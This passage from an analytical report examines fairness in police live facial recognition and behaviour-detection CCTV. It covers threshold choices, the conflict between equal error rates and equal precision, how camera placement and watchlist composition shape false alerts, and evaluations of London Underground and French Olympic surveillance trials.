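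Lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 would add few false alerts in Essex, where watchlists average about 2,000 images. Since false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list, the expected rate for Black women would be about one in 11,000 at a threshold of 55 and one in 1,800 at 45. These estimates are rough, because all the false alerts for Black women at 55 came from one woman.

Among men, both gaps seem to have the same cause. The software gives higher scores to pairs of Black men's photographs than to pairs of white men's, whether or not the two pictures show the same man. A stricter threshold for Black men would therefore reduce both gaps. With thresholds of 63 for Black men and 55 for white men, the system would have found 87 per cent of the Black men it was looking for and 86 per cent of the white men, with no false alerts for either group. Among women, a stricter threshold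 for Black women would reduce their false alerts but create a new inequality. The software already finds Black and white women at about the same rate, so the change would cause it to miss more of the Black women it was looking for, including any missing persons.

The force chose its threshold by weighing missed offenders against false alarms rather than by equalising error rates. The Cambridge researchers thought it could safely lower the threshold. The police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need, or above 55, where the system would miss more dangerous offenders. He doubted that even a threshold of 51 was worthwhile, since it would raise correct identifications by 1.7 percentage points and false alarms by 0.23 points.

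### Why equal error rates give unequal precision

Even if a force equalised both error rates, an alert could still be more likely to be correct for one group than for another. Suppose that 100,000 people from each of two groups walk past a camera. The base rate is 1 per cent in group A and 0.1 per cent in group B. The system has a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent in both groups.

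| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People on the watchlist | 1,000 | 100 |
| True alerts | 900 | 90 |
| False alerts | 990 | 999 |
| All alerts | 1,890 | 1,089 |
| Precision | 47.6% | 8.3% |

Nearly half of the alerts about members of group A are correct, but eleven in twelve alerts about members of group B are wrong. The reason is visible in the formula for precision, which Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, use in their analysis of the problem. If b is the base rate, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

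precision = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F).

In each group, the ratio of true to false alerts is b/(1 − b) × T/F, where b is the base rate, T is the true positive rate and F is the false positive rate. Parity makes T/F the same for both groups, so the ratio can differ only if the base rates differ. As long as the system correctly flags somebody, precision is equal only if the base rates are equal or there are no false alerts.

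A force could insist on equal precision instead. To raise group B's precision to 47.6 per cent without missing more of its wanted members, it would have to cut the group's false alerts from 999 to 99. The false positive rate would then be 0.1 per cent for group B and still 1 per cent for group A, so an innocent member of A would be ten times as likely as an innocent member of B to set off an alert.

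Alexandra Chouldechova proved this conflict between precision and error rates in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result for calibrated risk scores in 2016. A score is calibrated if, in each group, 30 per cent of the people given a 30 per cent chance of having the property really have it, and likewise for every other value. Unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, the average calibrated score cannot be equal across the two groups both among people who have the property and among people who do not.

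Both results came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program had labelled 45 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend. The program's maker answered that its high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. The two sides used different measures, and an imperfect program could not satisfy both when the groups' base rates were unequal.

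How much the conflict matters depends on the number of false alerts. By February 2026, Essex Police had recorded 350 positive alerts and four false ones, so precision was about 99 per cent overall. When false alerts are that rare, precision is unlikely to differ much between groups, except those with very few alerts. The conflict is more serious when a system produces many false alerts for each correct one. Checking for the conflict requires knowing how many people from each group are on the watchlist. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO calls on forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the composition of watchlists, but Essex does not normally collect these group counts.

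### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

The proofs show that some measure of fairness must be given up, but not which one. Penn and Patty point out that equal error rates may benefit one group and equal precision another, and that the statistics do not determine whose errors matter more.

Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that error rates are a better guide to fairness than precision is. Precision concerns what an officer should believe after an alert, whereas fairness is usually about how people treat one another. The balance between false positives and false negatives reflects how decision-makers weigh the harm of stopping an innocent person against the harm of missing a wanted one. If that balance differs between groups, decision-makers may be giving one group's interests less weight. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason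 to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself.

Robert Long (2021) rejected even that role for the false positive rate, arguing that equal rates are morally irrelevant and do not measure fairness. One reason to agree is that a group's rate is an average over people who face very different risks. A woman who resembles nobody on the watchlist is unlikely to set off an alert, whatever the rate for her group. But the officers who choose a threshold do not know who will walk past, and the group's average is their best estimate of the risk they impose on its members.

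In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Brian Hedden imagines that everyone holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor forecasts heads whenever that chance is above one half. People go into two rooms at random. Suppose that in room A ten people hold coins with a 90 per cent chance of heads and ten hold coins with a 10 per cent chance, while in room B the chances are 60 and 40 per cent. In both rooms about ten of the twenty coins should land heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the expected false positive rate is 10 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, and precision is 90 per cent in room A and 60 per cent in room B. The predictor has used all the available evidence and applied the same rule to everyone, so Hedden concludes that fairness requires neither equal false positive rates nor equal precision. Of the measures he considers,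 he concludes that only calibration could be necessary for fairness.

The example shows that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness, but they may still be good evidence of it, so Hellman's more cautious claim can stand. Eleonora Viganò and colleagues, in *People Are Not Coins* (2022), also questioned whether the example applies to people, because the number on a coin describes that coin, while most predictions about a person come from data about other people. David Gray Grant went further in 2023, defending a revised version of equalised odds as a requirement of fair procedure.

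Face recognition also differs from the coins because developers can improve the software, as Idemia's results show, whereas nobody could have predicted the tosses in room B any better. Cognitec's scores would also trouble Hedden because they were not calibrated. The same score was weaker evidence of a match for Black women than for white women.

Calibration is not enough either. If a police force installed worse cameras in one district, it could recalibrate the scores to reflect the weaker evidence. People in that district would still suffer more errors because of how the force had spent its money.

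### Changing what follows an alert

Penn and Patty try to resolve the conflict by changing the base rates. Chouldechova and Kleinberg's group took people's behaviour as fixed. In Penn and Patty's model, people decide whether to comply with a rule, knowing that a system will classify them imperfectly and that the result has consequences.

Suppose, for example, that a ticket inspection system has probability T of clearing a passenger who has paid and probability F of clearing one who has not. Let r be the value of being cleared, such as the fine avoided. Paying raises the chance of clearance by T − F, so it is worthwhile if r(T − F) is at least as large as the passenger's personal cost of paying. The designer first equalises T and F across groups by making some decisions at random, as Hardt and colleagues proposed, and then adjusts r for each group until the same share of each pays. Error rates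 and base rates are then equal across groups, so precision is too.

The groups now face unequal consequences. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, 50 per cent of one group would comply without any incentive, but only 16 per cent of the other, whose members face higher costs of complying. Setting r at zero for the advantaged group and at 1/(T − F) for the disadvantaged group brings both to 50 per cent. In the ticket example, this would mean fining members of the disadvantaged group but not the others for the same verdict. The zero is a simplification, but whenever one group's costs are higher across the board, its members must face higher stakes for compliance to be equal.

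Equal stakes can produce equal compliance when the two groups' costs overlap in certain ways. In another example, one group's costs are lower on average but vary more, and a strong enough incentive brings compliance to 84 per cent in both groups. In a less attractive case, equal stakes equalise behaviour only by penalising compliance, which falls to 16 per cent in both groups.

The model fits fare evasion better than a police watchlist because Penn and Patty exclude behaviour that has already happened, such as past crimes. Setting up a police camera cannot change whether a man is wanted for last year's burglary. Penn and Patty do not recommend unequal penalties, though they note that governments already scale some fines and benefits to income. A fine that varied with race would be much harder to defend.

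Police can still reduce the harm of a wrong flag without distinguishing between groups. They could make brief, discreet identity checks the norm, which harm an innocent person less than a public stop with a threat of arrest. In the worked example, precision would still be 47.6 per cent for one group and 8.3 per cent for the other, but each of the 1,989 people wrongly flagged would suffer less harm.

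## If error rates were equal, who would still be stopped most?

A discreet identity check limits the harm of each wrong flag. But even if the chance of an error per scan is the same for every group, a group whose members pass the cameras more often will be wrongly flagged more often.

### The same error rate, ten times the false alerts

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 100,000 people living in the same city, none of them on the watchlist. The system wrongly flags one scan in 10,000 in both groups. Only group A lives near a high street where the police often set up cameras.

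| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Scans per person per year | 20 | 2 |
| Scans per year | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| False alerts per 10,000 scans | 1 | 1 |
| False alerts per year | 200 | 20 |

A member of group A has about a one in 500 chance of a false alert in a year, and a member of group B about one in 5,000. To equalise those chances by adjusting the software, the police would have to cut group A's false positive rate to one in 100,000 scans, and the two groups' error rates would then be unequal.

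Passing cameras more often also makes a correct alert more likely. Suppose a camera recognises a wanted man on half of his passes, as in the Cambridge study. If each pass is independent, the police have a 75 per cent chance of finding him after two passes and are almost certain to find him after 20. In practice the passes are not independent, because a poor watchlist photograph is likely to prevent a match every time.

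An auditor who counted false positives per person per year, instead of per scan, would find a tenfold gap between the groups and conclude that the system fails parity. Defenders of parity could adopt that measure, but it requires knowing how often the same people return, and live systems delete the templates of people who set off no alert. The police would have to either keep those templates, which would be more intrusive, or estimate repeat visits from surveys.

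### Who the police search for

In retrospective search, the people falsely matched are those in the custody database, and each person's risk depends partly on how often the police search for people of their group.

In its test of Cognitec's software, the National Physical Laboratory used searches for volunteers who were not in the database and recorded the group of the stranger the software ranked first. It then reweighted the searches to match the population of England and Wales in the 2021 census, and again to match police arrest figures. The percentages are each group's share of the top-ranked strangers.

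| People searched for | Threshold | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | None | 17% | 19% | 20% | 15% | 17% | 13% |
| As in census | None | 11% | 12% | 5% | 5% | 36% | 30% |
| As in arrests | None | 4% | 19% | 4% | 10% | 16% | 47% |
| Equal numbers | 0.70 | 20% | 19% | 37% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| As in census | 0.70 | 17% | 15% | 15% | 5% | 33% | 16% |
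| As in arrests | 0.70 | 4% | 27% | 9% | 16% | 14% | 29% |

At a threshold of 0.70, switching the people searched for from equal numbers of each group to the arrest mix cuts Black women's share of the false candidates from 37 to 9 per cent and raises white men's from 4 to 29 per cent. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for "can have a larger effect on equitability than algorithmic bias".

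The last row still shows the software's bias. Black women account for 1 per cent of the arrests used in the weighting but 9 per cent of the false candidates, and Asian men account for 7 per cent of the arrests but 27 per cent of the false candidates. White men account for 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of the false candidates.

If the software had equal false positive rates and confused people only with members of their own group, each group's share of the false candidates would equal its share of the searches. White men would then make up 69 per cent of the false candidates. This would not necessarily be unfair to white men, because they may also make up most of the database, which would spread the risk over more people. If Black men were the subject of 20 per cent of searches but made up only 10 per cent of the photographs, each Black man on file would face twice the average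 risk of a false match, even with equal error rates.

The arrest figures are only a proxy for the ethnic mix of the people the police search for, which nobody can determine from CCTV stills.

### When coincidences add up

In the worked example, ten times the exposure produces ten times the false alerts. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, describes systems in which the disparity in false alerts grows much faster than the exposure. These systems collect many facts about each person, such as places visited or payments made, and flag anyone who matches a suspicious profile on enough of them.

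Suppose such a system checks k facts, and an innocent person matches on each with probability p. The expected number of chance matches is λ = kp, and the system flags anyone with at least m matches. When k is large and p is small, the number of matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, so

P(flag | innocent) ≈ 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(m−1)/(m−1)!).

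Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people under a system that checks 100 facts about each person and flags anyone with three or more matches. In the lightly watched neighbourhood, the chance that any one fact matches (p) is 0.005, so the average number of matches per person (λ) is 0.5 and the system flags 1.4 per cent of residents. In the heavily watched one, p is 0.02, so λ is 2 and the system flags 32.3 per cent. Four times the exposure leads to about 23 times as many false alerts, 32,300 against 1,400, because a false alert takes three coincidences and greater exposure makes each more likely. When matches are very rare, the ratio approaches 4 × 4 × 4, or 64.

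A stricter common threshold reduces false alerts but increases the ratio between the two neighbourhoods. If the system required five matches, it would flag about 5,300 people in the heavily watched neighbourhood and 17 in the other, a ratio of about 300.

Separate thresholds would nearly remove the disparity in Pollanen's example, so his conclusion that adjusting thresholds cannot remove it is too strong. If the system required six matches in the heavily watched neighbourhood and three in the other, it would flag 1.7 per cent of residents in the first and 1.4 per cent in the second. Pollanen concedes that separate thresholds might equalise the rates, but objects that they merely encode the unequal exposure in another form. Separate thresholds might also cause the system to miss more guilty people in the heavily watched neighbourhood. Pollanen's model cannot show how many, because it includes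 no guilty people.

The model also assumes that the facts are independent, but real ones tend to occur together, which Pollanen argues usually makes false alerts more common. He had no data from a working surveillance system, so he illustrated the effect with American census records, treating 15 attributes, such as having a degree, having a high income or being married, as if they were grounds for suspicion. Asian and Pacific Islander men had about 2.5 times as many matches on average as Black women. They were four times as likely to reach three matches and about 107 times as likely to reach seven. This confirms the arithmetic, but having a degree does not measure exposure to surveillance, and different attributes could have reversed the order of the groups.

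Live face recognition works differently. A single similarity score above the threshold is enough for an alert, so false alerts rise roughly in proportion to the number of scans. Pollanen's result applies to systems that pool a person's records over time. In those systems, a parity check would detect the problem, because unequal exposure has already made the false positive rates unequal.

### Eight of ten false alerts in London

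The Metropolitan Police's figure that eight in ten false alerts involved Black people is based on only ten alerts, counted in its annual report for September 2024 to September 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to each of the other six for under five minutes. The force puts the false alert rate at 0.0003 per cent, or about one in 300,000 faces. At that rate, one group in the worked example would have about seven false alerts a year and the other fewer than one. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, published after it won the 2026 High Court case, gives a newer count of 12 false alerts in a year.

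Whether so few alerts can show a real imbalance depends on the racial makeup of the crowds. In Thornton Heath in Croydon, one of the 2024 deployment areas listed in the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), 40 per cent of residents are Black. If every crowd had been 40 per cent Black and everyone in it had run the same risk of a false alert, there would have been only about a 1 per cent chance that eight or more of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The crowds would have had to be about half Black for that chance to reach 5 per cent, so where the deployments took place is unlikely to explain the imbalance on its own.

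The make-up of the watchlist may explain part of the rest, since a list with many Black faces gives Black passers-by more potential lookalikes. Suppose the crowd is 40 per cent Black, 40 per cent white and 20 per cent Asian, the watchlist is 50, 40 and 10 per cent respectively, and the software mistakes people only for others in their own group, at the same rate in each group. Black people would then account for 53 per cent of false alerts, and at least eight out of ten alerts would involve Black people about 8 per cent of the time. Placement and the watchlist could together produce the London figures without any bias in the software, but only if crowds and lists were as skewed as these. Biased software could also produce those figures, and ten alerts are too few to show which explanation is right.

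False alerts are a small part of what happens at these deployments. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of each deployment, lists 30 at North End, Croydon's main shopping street, between 9 January and 15 October. The cameras scanned about 620,000 faces and raised 421 alerts, of which the force recorded one as false. The alerts led to 238 arrests, and the force recorded the outcome of 137 alerts as "no action". Officers may never have approached some of those 137 people. A system with no false alerts would still have produced nearly the same number of stops. Who gets stopped depends mainly on where the police put the cameras and whom they put on the watchlist.

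### Where the cameras go

*The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) counts deployments in each borough since 2020. Garbett is a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the police to stop using the technology. Westminster had 75 deployments, Croydon 55, Newham 35 and Barnet one. Per resident, Croydon had more than 50 times as many as Barnet.

In 2025, 63 per cent of the force's deployments (145 of 231) were in wards where the white share of residents was below the London average. Garbett takes this as evidence of uneven use, but it would be weak evidence if 60 per cent of Londoners lived in such wards. The split by Black population was more even. Garbett's earlier research found that just over half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with an above-average Black population, and SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, a local news report,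 gives the 2025 share as almost half.

The resident population is also a poor guide to who passes the cameras. Many of the people on Oxford Street live elsewhere, so Westminster's high rate per resident is weak evidence of how often its residents pass a camera. Under the plans for the West End in the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, visitors and commuters would make up a larger share of the people scanned. At North End, by contrast, many of the same local people probably pass the cameras week after week.

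SE Londoner reports the force's explanation that it deploys at crime hotspots, which often overlap with deprived communities. Its policy defines a hotspot as an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Officers may judge this from crime data, intelligence or "operational experience as to future criminality". The last of these lets officers rely on their own expectations. The definition does not determine how often the cameras return to a hotspot.

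If arrests made with the cameras raised an area's recorded crime rate, each deployment would help to justify the next. Officers told Garbett that the rate reflects crimes committed in the area, not these arrests, and she has asked the Mayor to confirm this in writing. Past deployments can influence the choice of site in other ways. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* reports that the force chose Croydon for its fixed cameras partly because it had deployed there before.

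### Who is on the watchlist

The Metropolitan Police's watchlists include suspects, people wanted by the courts, and people subject to court orders or to supervision as sex offenders. Earlier decisions by police and courts therefore affect who is on the list. If officers are quicker to arrest Black suspects, or courts are quicker to impose conditions on them, more Black people will be eligible for the list even if its compilers never consider ethnicity.

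The force says that it uses intelligence to draw up a tailored list for each deployment. Garbett suspects that it adds names to a standing list, and the log supports this. On 6 January 2026, the force used 16,843 images in Ilford and 16,834 in Harrow, on the other side of London. Similar totals don't prove that the names were the same, but lists tailored to each place would probably differ more in size. If most of the list is the same across London, the police are looking for mostly the same people wherever they put the cameras, even though different people walk past.

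Big Brother Watch's investigations lead told SE Londoner that the watchlist disproportionately targets ethnic minorities. That is plausible, but the article gives no breakdown of the list. Essex Police does not normally collect such a breakdown because, it says, it selects people solely on crime data and intelligence, without reference to personal characteristics.

That reason is a defence against an accusation of deliberate targeting, but a list compiled without regard to ethnicity can still contain one group far out of proportion to its share of the population. The missing breakdown also limits the force's finding that outcomes do not differ between groups. The force can use its records to check whether officers treat Black and white people alike once the system has flagged them, but not whether Black people are more likely to be on the list or whether any difference reflects offending.

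### Does exposure follow crime?

Unequal exposure may be justified if cameras are placed where crime or victims' needs are greatest. People who live near a crime hotspot are more likely to be robbed or assaulted there, and moving the cameras to a quieter borough to equalise exposure could leave them less protected. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests in the Metropolitan Police's annual report were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Garbett points out that theft was the most common type of offence, but shoplifting and burglary also harm people.

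This reply is strongest when the people who bear the burden also get the protection. A Croydon shopper who passes the cameras every week runs a higher risk of a false alert than someone in Barnet, but at recent rates the risk is tiny, and she may also be safer. The reply is weaker if the cameras do little to reduce crime. The force says crime fell during the Croydon pilot, but it might have fallen anyway, and only a comparison with similar town centres would show how much the cameras contributed.

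Evidence from stop and search is a reason not to assume that crime explains the pattern. Police in England and Wales stopped and searched Black people 4.5 times as often as white people in 2022/23, according to Home Office data cited by SE Londoner. McNeill (2026), in *Investigating Disproportionality in Stop and Search in London*, writes that the disparity in London has been largely consistent for years and has "no clear explanation". Small studies she cites found that officers recorded vaguer grounds for searching Black Londoners. Live facial recognition depends less on an officer's suspicion of an individual, since the camera scans everybody, but police still use discretion in choosing sites and compiling watchlists.

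SE Londoner also reports that arrests from live facial recognition are spread across London differently from offences. This is weak evidence of unfair placement, because arrests can happen only where police deploy the technology, and a person wanted for an offence in Barnet may be caught in Croydon.

A better test of placement would compare the hotspots the police chose with places that also qualified but were not chosen. It should measure crime from victims' reports as far as possible, because recorded drug and weapons offences partly reflect where officers search. If two places had similar crime levels but the one with more Black residents got more deployments, crime would not explain the difference.

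Researchers could compare the people on the watchlist with everyone who was eligible for it, such as all those with an outstanding warrant for the same type of offence. They could also check how often correct alerts led to no action. If this happened more often for Black people, it might mean that police list them on weaker grounds. Researchers would have to compare people listed for the same reason, because an officer who stops a registered sex offender and finds him obeying his court order has no further action to take.

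Police already hold most of these data. Custody records usually include ethnicity, and the force was able to tell Liberty Investigates that a London watchlist included an average of 105 under-18s, so a demographic count is feasible. The deployment log records the number of faces but not their ethnicity. Observers could estimate the ethnic mix by counting a sample of the crowd at each site, without identifying anyone.

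## How does a behaviour classifier decide what counts as suspicious?

The labels for a behaviour classifier come from somebody's decision about which movements count as loitering or aggression, since nobody keeps a watchlist of loiterers or aggressive passengers.

Critics of parity centrally argue that a system can apply an unsound decision about what counts as suspicious equally accurately to every group, and so pass a parity test, while still sending staff mainly after harmless people from one group. The argument covers software that monitors exams or infers emotions as well as cameras in public places. It applies to every stage at which designers and operators set a norm, from choosing which acts to detect to deciding how to respond to an alert.

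### Rules for a Tube station

Between October 2022 and September 2023, Transport for London (TfL) ran software on the live CCTV of Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London. Staff and specialists narrowed 77 possible uses to 11, ranging from helping wheelchair users to counting fare evaders, according to *Smart Stations*, TfL's internal review of the trial.

Each use needed a rule simple enough for software to apply. The system raised an alert when someone sat on a bench for more than ten minutes or loitered in the ticket hall for more than 15. TfL based some of its time limits on how people had behaved before suicide attempts on its network. Where trains come every few minutes, someone who sits on a platform bench for more than ten minutes has probably let several go by, but they may be in distress or just waiting for a friend. The bench rule produced 1,953 alerts, which,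 like all TfL's counts, include rehearsals.

TfL also wanted to detect aggression but could not get the training data. It used "arms raised" as the trigger instead, because it reasoned that aggressive people often raise their arms. Techdirt objects in *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* that a passenger might also do this out of frustration or to get someone's attention. TfL itself thought that staff who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could raise their arms to call for help, so the same movement could come from an attacker or a victim. The trigger produced 66 alerts during a trial in which nobody reported any violence against staff.

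Supervisors could mark an alert as valid or invalid. An alert was valid if the software had correctly identified the behaviour in TfL's requirements, even if no action was needed, so a passenger waving to a friend counted as a correct detection.

A rule can flag the wrong people even when the software applies it correctly. One of TfL's fare evasion rules covered "tailgating", in which two people pass through a ticket gate together. The software detected this accurately, but at school travel times many of the alerts were for parents with children. Staff marked these alerts invalid, and the team configured the system to ignore tailgaters shorter than the gate. The alerts had been valid under TfL's own definition, but the team changed what it was looking for because someone had looked at the pictures. Comparing error rates for adults and children might not have revealed the problem, because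 the software could have been equally good at detecting tailgaters of any age.

TfL also changed how it responded to alerts. At first it blurred every face and used the fare alerts only to study patterns. For the second six months it unblurred the faces of suspected fare evaders so that inspectors could look for repeat offenders. Staff filed too few reports to build any cases, but a wrong alert could now have led inspectors to stop someone, whereas before it would only have made the statistics less accurate.

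### Where the examples come from

Once designers have chosen an act, they need examples of it. At Willesden Green, staff spent many days acting out behaviours the software was meant to detect, such as falling to the floor. A police firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun around the closed station. Acted examples show what the designers think the behaviour looks like, which may differ from how it really looks. PoliticsHome's *Test tube* points out that no real weapon incident occurred during the trial, so nobody could check whether the detector worked outside rehearsals.

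Developers can also pay people to label recordings, and the labels then depend on the question the developers ask. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (2023), Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues asked some volunteers to record facts about photographs, such as whether a dog looked aggressive. They showed other volunteers a rule that depended on those facts, such as a ban on aggressive dogs in a block of flats, and asked whether each dog broke it. The factual labels implied more violations, and software trained on them was harsher. Similarly, annotators who mark everyone who "stands around for a long time" might produce a stricter loitering detector than annotators who decide whether staff should approach each person.

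A developer could also use past police records, labelling footage as suspicious if it came shortly before a stop or an arrest. The software would then learn what had attracted officers' attention, even when they were mistaken, and would treat offences nobody noticed as normal. If officers had stopped Black people on vaguer grounds, as McNeill's sources suggest they do in London, the classifier could reproduce that pattern and still score well against labels based on police records.

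### Learning what is normal

Video anomaly detection appears to avoid these problems because it can be trained without examples of wrongdoing. A common method trains software on hours of ordinary footage until it can predict the next frame from the previous few. When something unfamiliar happens, the prediction is poor, and the size of the error becomes an anomaly score. A high enough score triggers an alert.

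Somebody still has to choose the ordinary footage. If nobody in it uses crutches or sleeps on a bench, the software may give a high score to people who do. Software trained on footage of weekday commuters might treat an entire Sunday market as anomalous. Such software measures how rare something is in one place over one period, but many rare things are harmless and some common ones, such as pickpocketing at a busy station, are not.

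Researchers who test these systems must also decide which events count as abnormal. A widely used test set from the University of California, San Diego, released in 2010, shows pedestrians on campus walkways. Its training footage contains only people walking. The events labelled abnormal are mostly cyclists, skaters, small carts and people who cut across the path or walk on the grass, but they include a few people in wheelchairs. To get a perfect score on this test, software would have to flag every wheelchair user.

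### Does the label measure what it should?

Social scientists face a similar problem when they measure things they cannot observe directly, such as poverty or intelligence. They call such a thing a construct, and ask whether a measure of it has construct validity, meaning that it captures what it claims to capture. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this idea to computer systems that judge people. Aggression is a construct, which TfL measures by raised arms.

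Jacobs and Wallach set out seven aspects of construct validity. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a study of search rankings, restates several of them as questions that are easy to apply to the raised-arms rule. One is whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. The rule produced 66 alerts but no violence was reported, so the two measures disagree, although some alerts were rehearsals and passengers may have fought without anyone reporting it. Another is what else the measure captures, and this rule also captures waving, stretching and cheering. It misses some threats too, because a man can threaten someone with his hands in his pockets.

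*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises Jacobs and Wallach as arguing that validity is a matter of degree and depends on the use. Spending ten minutes on a platform bench may be a tolerable sign that someone needs help, but it would be a poor sign that they are selling drugs, even if the software timed them to the second.

Measures of fairness need the same scrutiny. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) credits Jacobs and Wallach with showing that these measures routinely measure something other than what they are meant to. Whether equal error rates amount to fair treatment depends on how well the label "suspicious" matches the behaviour it is supposed to identify.

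### A tenfold difference behind equal error rates

Suppose a city installs a loitering detector to find drug dealers. It flags 95 per cent of people who stand still long enough to count as loitering and 2 per cent of everyone else. These rates are the same for housed and homeless people, so the system satisfies parity. But 30 per cent of homeless people stand still for that long, compared with 1 per cent of housed people, because homeless people have fewer places to go.

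| | Housed | Homeless |
|---|---|---|
| People who pass the camera | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Stand still long enough to count | 100 | 3,000 |
| Flagged among those who count | 95 | 2,850 |
| Flagged among the rest | 198 | 140 |
| All flagged | 293 | 2,990 |

If none of these 20,000 people is dealing drugs, every alert is a false alarm for the behaviour the city wants to detect. The system wrongly flags 2.9 per cent of housed people and 29.9 per cent of homeless people, a tenfold difference. The usual audit figures would hide this difference. Precision measured against the loitering label is 32 per cent for housed people and 95 per cent for homeless people, so the system would seem more reliable for the group it wrongly flags more often.

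The size of the gap follows from a short formula. Let q be the share of a group's innocent people who meet the definition of loitering, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, both measured against that definition. If T and F are the same for innocent people as for everyone else, as they must be here because everyone is innocent, then

P(flag | innocent) = F + (T − F)q.

If the true positive rate (T) and false positive rate (F) are the same for both groups, the gap between the shares of each group flagged is (T − F) times the difference in q, the share of each group that loiters. Here that is 0.93 × 0.29, or 27 percentage points. Improving the software widens the gap. A perfect loitering detector, with T at 100 per cent and F at zero, would flag 100 housed people and 3,000 homeless people, thirty times as many.

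Defenders of parity can correctly reply that the city measured errors against the wrong label. If it had counted false positives among people who weren't dealing drugs, it would have found rates of 2.9 and 29.9 per cent, and the system would have failed the parity test. The fault is in the label, not in the arithmetic of parity. But someone has to suspect the label before they can replace it, and the replacement is harder to observe. A stopwatch can measure how long a man stood outside a shop, but finding out why he stood there requires talking to him or watching him for longer. For a label such as "suspicious", there may be no further fact to find, because the word describes the observer's reaction.

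An auditor also has to compare the right groups. *Illuminating the Unseen* (Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of research on behavioural sensing, which infers such things as mood or activity from phones and other sensors. Only 5 per cent of the studies looked for harms to people with sensitive attributes, and 90 per cent of those considered only gender and age. Zhang and colleagues found differences between groups that such audits leave out, and correcting the errors for one attribute made the results worse for others. Their examples concern students' mental health and engagement, not policing, but a police audit by sex and ethnicity would also miss differences between other groups. In the loitering example, it would miss most of the gap unless homelessness was closely correlated with sex or ethnicity.

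Homeless people set off alerts in both the London trial and a French one, for different reasons. French software for detecting abandoned luggage sometimes mistook people who were sitting still, notably homeless people, for objects. Comparing error rates for housed and homeless people could expose that mistake. At Willesden Green, a "person on floor" trigger, which TfL introduced to help injured passengers, flagged rough sleepers and people begging at the entrances. These alerts were accurate, and TfL regarded them as useful because staff could provide "care and assistance", but staff elsewhere could use the same alerts to move people on.

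### Correct alerts that nobody needed in France

France authorised automated analysis of CCTV in May 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics, as an experiment at large sporting and cultural events. The software was allowed to look for eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, entry into a forbidden area, dense crowds and people moving the wrong way, but not to use facial recognition. Supporters argued that people could not keep up with the number of cameras. The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen staff to watch them.

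The Comité d'évaluation's official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), had to define a correct alert before counting any. It distinguished "technical" false positives, in which the software misread the scene, from "operational" ones, in which the software detected what its settings specified but the result was of no interest. If a suitcase stands alone on the screen for a minute while its owner waits just out of shot, the alert is technically correct but operationally a false positive.

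The figures from the Olympic period show how much depends on this choice. RATP is the Paris public transport operator.

| Operator and event | Alerts | Technically correct | Operationally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 102 | 21 |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 42 | 2 |
| RATP, entry into a forbidden area | 1,546 | 1,222 | 11 |
| RATP, dense crowds | 346 | 305 | 1 |

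For entry into forbidden areas, RATP's precision was 79 per cent by the technical standard and 0.7 per cent by the operational one. The comparison is a little unfair to the software because RATP counted an alert as relevant only if staff passed it to the control centre. So many police and security staff were on the ground during the Games that they were often already dealing with the situation. SNCF's figures do not depend on whether staff passed alerts on. Of its 102 correct detections of abandoned objects, 81 were cleaning equipment.

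Staff workload also influenced the thresholds. Operators often set the crowd detector to respond only above five people per square metre, partly to spare their staff unnecessary alerts. It detected no dense crowds at the Cannes film festival. RATP set the minimum speed for a "crowd movement" so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. At one Olympic site, by contrast, committee members saw that a single step in the wrong direction could set off an alert.

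The law limited the experiment to preventing terrorism and serious threats to people's safety. The software looked for events that might indicate such dangers, but the link was often weak. Some of the people SNCF detected in forbidden areas had gone there to urinate. Nobody could have checked whether the system's error rates were equal across groups, because operators seldom looked for the events it missed, even though the committee had asked them to check samples of the footage.

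### The experiment grows

The committee found the system's practical value "limited but real" and concluded that its design and use at the time did not infringe civil liberties. A mission of the French Sénat judged the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it. Supporters in the Assemblée nationale described a "positive" record that had shown the technology's operational relevance. That is hard to reconcile with the few interventions the committee counted, four by SNCF and one by the Paris police during the Olympic and Paralympic Games.

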